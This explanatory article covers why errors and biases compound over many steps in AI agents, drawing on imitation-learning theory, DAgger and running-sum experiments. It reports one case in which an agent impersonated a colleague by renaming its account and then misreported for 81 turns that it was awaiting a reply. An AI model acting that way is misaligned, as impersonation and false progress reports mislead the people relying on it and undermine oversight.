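# How errors and biases compound in long-running AI agents, and why single-turn tests may not predict it

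## How small errors add up over many steps

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting through tools, such as a web browser or a booking service, and reading what comes back. A chatbot answering one question stops after one response, but an agent arranging a trip searches for flights, picks one, pays, looks for a hotel, and continues until the itinerary is complete or it gives up. One cycle of reasoning, action and response from the environment is a *step*. A *run*, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the whole sequence of steps from the start of the task to its end. The *horizon* is the length of the task, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, treats the horizon as a property of the task, not of the system attempting it.

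Suppose the traveller writes that the conference starts on 5/6, meaning 5 June, and the agent reads it as 6 May. It finds a good fare for 5 May, a hotel for three nights from that date, and a museum ticket for the afternoon of 7 May. Each later choice is sensible given the date the agent is working with, so one mistake in perhaps forty steps makes the whole trip wrong. No tool returns an error message, because the May dates can also be booked.

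A *single-turn evaluation* scores one response to one prompt, with no later step depending on it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this as the main way of testing earlier language models. When a program can compare the response with a known answer, grading is fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and a developer can repeat thousands of such questions after every change. Testing a whole run also requires working tools, an environment to act on, and some way of inspecting the result. The guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, though success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

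A single-turn test of the trip agent would ask about the date in one item and the choice of flight in another, with the correct date supplied. The agent might get 39 of 40 items right. That score would accurately measure how well the agent handles individual steps, but it would be a poor predictor of whether the agent gets the whole trip right. How poor depends on how errors combine.

### The simple model

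If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and the task requires all *n* steps to be right, the probability of completing the task is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
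| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error in 37% of runs. At 99.9% per step, an agent completes 1,000 steps without error, also in 37% of runs. The results match because both agents average one error per run, and when error rates are small, the chance of an error-free run depends almost entirely on that average.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which success drops to a chosen level *s*, which gives ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps and an 80% chance of finishing about 22. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long, but it moves the score on a single-turn benchmark only from 99% to 99.9%, which looks as if progress is running out.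 The older and better-known reading of this curve is pessimistic, but Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

### LeCun's argument against language models

On 24 March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a slide declaring autoregressive language models doomed. He was taking part in the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Autoregressive models produce one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun's slides for a talk at MIT that July, *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), give the reasoning. All possible sequences of tokens form a branching tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If *e* is the probability that any one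 token leaves the smaller tree, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun called this unfixable "without a major redesign". In posts after the debate, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he granted that training can make *e* smaller but held that it cannot eliminate the problem.

The July slides attach no condition to the formula. By September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors". The formula's prediction depends heavily on that condition. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. *Beyond Exponential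 Decay* (2025) contrasts such rapid decay with the multi-page outputs that current models keep coherent.

Long outputs do not by themselves refute the formula, since *e* may be small. An error rate of about 1 in 4,300 gives an even chance of staying correct over 3,000 tokens. Revision is harder to reconcile with the formula, because a language model reasoning in text can write down a wrong intermediate answer and then replace it with a right one. A commenter under the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* made this the main objection, since the probability of a wrong final answer rises with the mistake and falls with the correction. Another commenter replied that a separate worry remains, which is that the longer a model writes, the further its text may drift from the kind of text it was trained on.

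LeCun still sees language models as essentially a dead end, Brown University (2026) reported in April. But the three limitations he lists in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) do not include compounding error. They are the unpredictable detail of the physical world, the lack of a world model to plan with, and the endless supply of questions that training did not cover. He also says there that a system can run its programs and check its proofs, which is a way of catching errors.

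### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant, and that no error is ever repaired. Sinha et al. and Miranda both list these three assumptions. Miranda says the algebra is fine and the question is whether the assumptions describe the systems people actually run.

If errors are not independent, the success rate can be higher or lower than the simple model predicts. Suppose the error rate averages 1% over 100 steps, but half the runs are on easy tasks with no errors and the other half are on hard tasks with an error rate of 2%. The easy runs always succeed and the hard ones succeed 13% of the time, so the overall success rate is 57%, compared with 37% in the simple model. When errors are concentrated in a few runs, more of the other runs are free of them. The bad runs then contain more errors, as with the misread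 date, where one cause produces a string of wrong bookings. If instead every run contains exactly one error at an unpredictable step, the average error rate is still 1%, but no run succeeds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore treat *p*ⁿ only as a baseline, since the true success rate may be well above or well below it.

A changing error rate has a more predictable effect. If the rate stays at 1% for 100 steps, the chance of a run with no errors is 37%. If it climbs steadily from 1% to 3%, that chance drops to 13%. If it falls steadily from 1% to zero, as it might for an agent that learns its way around a website, the chance rises to 61%. In general, the chance of an error-free run is the product of the chances of getting through each step, each of which is one minus that step's error rate, or what statisticians call the hazard rate. Sinha and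 colleagues observed a rising rate, which a test of the first step alone would miss. The rise came partly from self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in view.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes another kind of variation, in which a small fraction of "key" tokens carries most of the risk. If only 10 steps in 100 are risky, and each has a 1% chance of error, the chance of a run with no errors is about 90%. The chance is this high only because the total risk is smaller. If the total risk stays the same as for 100 steps at 1%, each of the 10 steps has a 10% chance of error, and the chance of a run with no errors is about 35%, slightly worse than if the risk were spread evenly. Key tokens are therefore a reason to expect more reliable long runs only if 1% was too high as an average across all steps.

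Repair always helps, and it can change the prediction more than any other factor. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs have avoided final failure after 100 steps, and only about 5% are still clean, which matches *p*ⁿ. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of returning to clean at each step, about 60% of runs avoid final failure, even though clean runs become contaminated at the same rate as before. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real agent, but they show why even a carefully measured per-step error rate is not enough to predict the outcome without the repair rate. Repair also adds steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures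 can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents often had evidence of an error but did not act on it. The researchers describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample included only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

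At the other extreme, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that corrects errors at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. For each move, the system made repeated fresh calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, giving it the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It discarded overlong or badly formatted responses and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

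If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is first to lead by *k* votes is 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). For *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the voted answer is wrong about once in a billion times. A run of a million steps then succeeds about 99.9% of the time, whereas without voting the probability would be less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because a short description of the disks contains everything the next step needs. Booking a trip is harder to divide into such self-contained steps, and if the agent has already written down the wrong date, every fresh call receives it.

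### Random error and steady bias

Voting also depends on errors differing from one attempt to the next. Statisticians call error that scatters *variance* and error that goes in the same direction each time *bias*, and the two grow at different rates over many steps.

Small errors in the same direction can add up to more than larger errors in random directions. An agent might, for example, keep a running estimate of a long project's cost and update it 1,000 times. If each update is off by 1, upwards or downwards with equal chance, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Each update adds 1 to the average square of the total error, because the products of different errors average to zero. After 1,000 updates the average squared error is therefore 1,000, and the typical error is its square root, about 32. If every update is instead too high by 0.1, nothing cancels and the estimate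 ends up 100 too high, which is about three times as far off even though each error is a tenth of the size.

Accumulated random error grows with the square root of the number of steps, while accumulated bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose one agent makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit per step, and another is off by 0.1 units in the same direction every step. After 10 steps, the first is typically off by about 3 units and the second by 1. Their errors are equal at 100 steps, but by 10,000 the first is off by about 100 units and the second by 1,000. A single-step test would therefore favor the agent that does worse on long tasks. If an agent has both kinds of error, it takes around 400 graded steps before the measured bias is likely to be two standard errors from zero. The grader also has to record the direction of each error, which a right-or-wrong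 mark leaves out.

Averaging many attempts at the same step also separates the two kinds of error, because it reduces scatter but leaves bias unchanged. Voting can make a biased step less accurate. If the right answer has a probability of only 40% and one wrong answer has the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right answer to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this danger before their long run. In two independent passes over 10,000 sampled steps, no step was wrong both times, so the errors were close to pure scatter. An agent that consistently misreads 5/6 as 6 May would fail such a check, because it would give the same wrong date almost every time, and voting would select that date.

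Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. One can measure the success rate *p* on isolated steps, raise it to the number of steps the task needs, and compare the result with the share of full runs that succeed. If fewer runs succeed than predicted, earlier errors may be causing later ones, or the agent may face harder situations in a run than in the test. If more succeed, the agent may be correcting its mistakes, or the errors may be concentrated in a few runs.

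## An imitation-trained driver that leaves the road

Robotics researchers ran into compounding errors long before language models existed, in systems that learned to drive by copying a person. *Imitation learning* trains a system on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, *behavior cloning*, the system learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, such as the steering angle for a given camera image. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the images show the road from there, and the trained system steers accurately as long as it stays there. Sooner or later it steers slightly too far left. The next image shows the road from a position the recordings hardly cover, so another error becomes more likely, and the car may drift further until it leaves the road.

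*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Here the system's own actions cause it. Testing the system on new images from the expert's drives would not reveal the problem, because the expert's steering determined the car's position in every image. A single-turn test of an agent would not reveal this kind of problem either if each item comes with a correct history, like the question about flights that supplied the right date.

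### How the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage grows at most with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound for a system with error rate *ε*, averaged over the situations the expert encounters, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the system's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most *εT*². If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number of wrong steps would be only *εT*.

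If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then until the system makes its first error, it is in exactly the situations the expert would have reached, and the measured error rates apply. Adding these rates over *T* steps gives a chance of at most *εT* that the system ever departs from the expert's path. After a departure the measured rates no longer apply, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong, for at most *T* errors. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most *εT*² expected errors.

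Suppose the error rate is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, and one error makes every later step wrong. An error at the first step spoils 100 steps, and one at the second spoils 99. The expected number of wrong steps is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5. The exact figure is 4.9, because only the first error in a run counts. The bound of 10 is twice as high because *ε* is an average over the steps, which allows all the errors to fall on the first step. That step would then have a 10% chance of going wrong and spoiling all 100, for an expected 10 wrong steps.

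| Steps | Runs with no error | Expected wrong steps if errors are independent | Expected wrong steps if one error spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 368 |

The share of error-free runs is *p*ⁿ under both assumptions. But over 100 steps, a run with an error contains about one wrong step if errors are independent and about 51 if the first error makes every later step wrong. This difference matters most when partly correct work has some value, or when each wrong step does further harm.

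The harm an error does also depends on whether it can still be corrected. Ross and colleagues measure this with *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road the expert steers back within seconds and *u* is small, but beside a cliff *u* can be as large as the number of steps remaining. If a system has error rate *ε* in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uεT*. So when mistakes are easy to repair, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, provided the system is also accurate after its own mistakes.

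### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data from the situations that the learner reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a first version of the learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and go back to step 2.

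The expert can also take control for some of the steps in the early rounds, when the learner is still poor enough to spend most of its time in situations that a better version would never reach. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one version of the learner has a cost that grows as *uεT*, where *ε* is now the lowest error rate that any single candidate policy achieves on the situations collected. (A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.)

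Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. A simple linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a human expert supplied the correct steering. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 images. A controller trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that chooses at random among several learned policies, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

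In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The measure was how far Mario got in stages that averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. With DAgger, he travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the planner took some of the steps in early rounds. The controller trained only on the planner's games stopped improving at a much shorter distance, and Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its games contained no examples of getting unstuck.

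The third experiment, on reading handwritten words, produced a much smaller gain. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Using the previous letter as a clue raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% when DAgger trained the system on its own guesses. A wrong guess in this task changes only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same, whereas a wrong turn of the wheel changes the whole view.

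Later work on neural networks for driving confirmed that accuracy on recorded images can be a poor guide to how well a model drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in driving quality. Choosing the test images and error measure carefully made the correlation with driving quality significantly stronger, so tests on recordings have some value, but a low average error did not guarantee good driving.

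### When length stops mattering

For a given average error rate, the *εT*² bound cannot be improved in general. But a developer usually starts with a set of demonstrations and wants to know how good a system they can produce from it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions, how good that system can be does not depend on the length of the task.

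Their analysis uses the *logarithmic loss*, the standard objective for training language models to predict text. The less probability the system gave to the expert's action, the larger the penalty. The penalties over a demonstration add up to the logarithm of one over the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits complete runs. Foster and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance of any error in a run directly, instead of multiplying the average error per step by *T* as the older argument does. They also show that the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whether the expert or the system is acting, since the two are in the same situations until they first disagree.

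If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a system trained on *N* demonstrations has an expected reward at most 8*R* × ln(2*M*/*δ*)/*N* below the expert's, with probability 1 − *δ*. *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn, and *M* is the number of policies that training could choose from. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, *R* is 1 and the run's length does not appear in the bound. If every step can earn a reward of 1, *R* equals the run's length, *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

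The guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among the *M* candidates. The system must also use largely the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise ln *M* grows with *T*. When the expert acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. When the guarantee's conditions hold, an algorithm like DAgger that consults the expert during training cannot do better in general, though Foster and colleagues expect consulting the expert to help in many practical cases.

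Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate expert networks of the same design, so the learner could represent the expert. Longer runs did not significantly widen the gap in normalized reward between learner and expert for a simulated two-legged walker or for the Atari game Beamrider. In a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, longer sequences did lead to worse imitation. The researchers attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network as the sequences grew.

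### Where compounding returns

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied learners that cannot represent the expert exactly, such as a small language model trained to imitate a larger one. Even if some version of the small model would come close to the expert over whole sequences, ordinary training may not find it. The squared distance between the trained model and the expert can exceed the smallest achievable value by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length. They prove that this problem affects every training objective that adds up losses token by token. Another method avoids the growth in principle but is computationally impractical.

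When an action can take any value in a range, as a steering angle can, an imitator will almost never match the expert exactly, so an argument based on the chance of any disagreement no longer helps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which the imitator's error in use, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result covers any imitator whose action is a smooth, fixed function of the current state, and it holds even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a small push die away quickly. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations, where imitating the expert well enough in both makes one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control at all gave larger errors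 at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

This is a worst case. The simulated walker also had continuous actions, but its imitators did not get noticeably worse over longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error if the system being controlled may itself be unstable.

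Many robots use *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, long enough chunks keep the error within a limit that does not grow with the length of the task. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested whether chunking helps because the robot makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, matched or beat chunking. The number of decisions is therefore a poor guide to how fast errors build up, even in a robot. One reason the older observations helped is that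 people do not react instantly, so these observations predicted the demonstrators' actions better than current ones. Acting on older observations also reduced compounding error, and in some other settings chunking had a further benefit similar to averaging several models.

### What carries over to language-model agents

For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the car's position includes the whole history of the run: the files it has changed, the tool results, and everything it has written. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far this history drifts by comparing runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten software problems with runs by two smaller models trained to imitate it. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated the distance between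 the smaller models' histories and Claude's. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Some of this distance may reflect different but equally good ways of working, so it measures distribution shift, not the number of mistakes.

Their remedy resembles DAgger. The student works on a problem for a random number of turns, up to 30, and then the expert takes over and finishes it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, which the expert then found and fixed. The researchers kept the successful runs and trained the student only on the expert's part. They tested a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It solved 31.2% of the problems before this training, 36.0% after training on 3,000 full expert runs, and 39.0% after training on 961 full expert runs and 961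 runs that the student had begun.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or a teacher model acted, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of turns shrank over time. At every turn, the teacher also supplied the action it would have taken. A student with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 22.9% when trained on the teacher's runs alone. The researchers also measured how much the student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. With training on the teacher's runs alone, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

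Both studies used fairly small models that learned mainly by imitation. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. This exposes the agent to the consequences of its own mistakes, but Li and colleagues point out that it typically provides only one reward for a whole run and doesn't show the agent what to do at each turn. Lauffer and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter student became much worse when they trained it entirely on its own successful runs. Successful runs can contain bad habits, such as repeatedly rereading a file before finding the answer, and training can reinforce them.

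The assumption that one error spoils everything afterwards fits many agents poorly. A coding agent can run a test, read the error message and restore an earlier version of a file, so *u* is often small. It is larger for the travel agent that has paid for a nonrefundable flight on the wrong date. There is also usually no single expert path from which to measure *ε*, since two good programmers may fix the same bug in different ways. A developer can still compare how often an agent gets the same decision wrong after a correct history and after a history it produced itself.

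## Keeping a running sum over thousands of turns

Sinha and colleagues made this comparison with a simple task that leaves the model almost nothing to decide. It gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total that started at zero, and replies with only the new total.

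In the paper's example, each turn supplies two words. The first turn supplies *alarm* (88) and *coach* (−31), so the correct reply is 57. The second supplies *doubt* (−64) and *cable* (−32), which brings the total to −39. A third turn with *alone* (46) and *brain* (−45) would bring it to −38. In this task, a step is one lookup and one addition, so each of these turns has two steps.

Sinha and colleagues distinguish *planning*, deciding what steps to take and in what order, from *execution*, carrying them out. An agent choosing a flight has to plan what to compare, know how to compare it, and then make all the comparisons without losing track. In the running-sum task, the words in each turn are the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so any mistake other than a wrongly formatted reply is an execution error. The researchers wanted to isolate execution because others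 had taken failures on long puzzles as evidence that language models cannot reason, even though the models had followed the right method for many steps before going wrong.

The researchers scored the replies in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* measures whether the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model answers −29 instead of −39 in the second turn, then correctly adds 1 to get −28 in the third, the third update counts as right. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the model is making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward.

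### From accuracy per step to length of task

Under the same assumptions as LeCun's argument, the probability of completing *H* steps without error is *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to the chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so the horizon is *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the error rate. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds more steps to the horizon when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

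A model with 99.9% accuracy per turn can keep a running sum correct for about ten times as many turns as a model with 99% accuracy, but a short test can easily miss this difference. On 100 independent questions, the 99% model gets a perfect score 37% of the time.

### Accuracy that falls along the way

The main experiment used one word per turn and seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Some errors were replies in the wrong format, such as a written-out sum instead of just the total, but these made up only about a tenth of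 most models' replies.

Turn accuracy fell as the run went on. The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers. When they were given each number and only had to add it to a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Separate tests of lookup and addition would have missed the difficulty of keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

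If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each step, the 50% horizon drops from 69 steps to about 28. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, estimated a rise of about that size for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on puzzles that require tracking an exact arrangement of items. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Guo and colleagues inferred the rise from overall success at different puzzle lengths, so they could not separate the effect of a longer text from that of the model's own earlier mistakes.

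### Rewriting the history

Sinha and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varying the share that were wrong. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The history had the same number of turns whatever its share of errors, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was completely correct, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, which is self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. But they too made more mistakes as the researchers put more errors into the history. A test that supplies a correct history would not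 detect this self-conditioning, even at turn 100.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. A model that can pick up a pattern from a few correct examples may also continue a pattern of errors. Their experiment shows that errors in the history cause more errors, but it doesn't test this explanation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a related effect in small models acting as agents, which tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed. Explicitly instructing them not to repeat the call made the repetition slightly worse. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong nearly eliminated the effect, which suggests that the models were copying text from their context.

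It is harder to say how much self-conditioning contributes to the failures of practical agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of failures looked like self-conditioning on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These judgments are subjective, and nobody manipulated the runs to test the cause. An agent may repeat a mistake because it has seen it before, or because whatever caused the mistake the first time is still there.

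### What reduced self-conditioning

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out their reasoning before answering. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right instead of continuing the text. It may also be because the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract only that thinking models self-condition less, and the stronger claim that thinking fixes the problem is based on one family of models doing one task.

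In the Qwen3 experiment, the software deleted the reasoning from previous turns, which can hurt performance in some cases. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 128-bit code. The computation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. Of the 34 runs on one provider's servers that produced a code, 21 (62%) were correct, whereas a constant accuracy of 99% per call would predict 14%. Another 71 runs produced no code, partly because the researchers aborted some of them during development. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning, and putting the same text back as ordinary messages didn't help.

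Sinha and colleagues also asked models to check the previous total every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Gemma3 12B lasted longer when the software gave it only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it received, the longer it lasted. This *sliding window* suits the running sum because the last total contains everything that matters from earlier turns. The travel agent could fail if the window no longer included the conference date.

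Majority voting helped only a little, much less than reasoning or using a larger model. In each turn, the researchers drew enough answers from Gemma3 12B to match the amount of text that step-by-step reasoning would have used, and kept the most common answer.

### How far the models of 2025 could add

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a thinking model could add in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. The paper's best-known figures come from this test, so they count steps rather than turns. The last column of the table applies the horizon formula to these figures.

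| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 got 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the implied difference in accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points. The numbers are rough because the researchers could afford only 20 to 50 samples for each frontier model, and developers have since replaced those models. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six steps.

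Unlike the runs over many turns, this test gives the model all the numbers at once, so it could in principle learn to add them in parallel instead of one by one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is thought to be harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but got substantially further with it.

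The blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025) reports an independent rerun of the researchers' code on 500-step sums spread over many turns, with thinking on. GLM-4 32B got 93% of runs entirely right, Grok 4 Fast 75%, and gpt-oss-120b 49%. If errors were independent, 93% and 49% would mean accuracies of 99.99% and 99.86% per step. This was a small hobby project, and the author suspected a technical problem with one of the other models. Like the researchers' work, though, it found that models a short test could barely tell apart differed greatly in how long they could keep a sum correct.

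### Old errors and new ones

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and say whether the code had appeared before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never lost count, but its error rate on recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

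The error rate rose because the task got harder: as the run went on, there were more old codes to confuse. The model recognized codes from 5 or 40 records earlier about as well late in the run as early on. The late errors came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records before, and from new codes that the model wrongly marked as repeats. An error rate can therefore rise without any self-conditioning.

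Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, so every total was wrong even though each update was right. This is the opposite of self-conditioning, in which a faulty history produces new mistakes, but the user still gets a wrong count. When the software repeated the correct count before every message, the model returned to it within one or two steps.

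However, reminders can also cause errors. When all the codes seen so far were listed before each record, the model made fewer errors in recognizing repeats but lost count in every run. A block of irrelevant text also made it lose count in every run.

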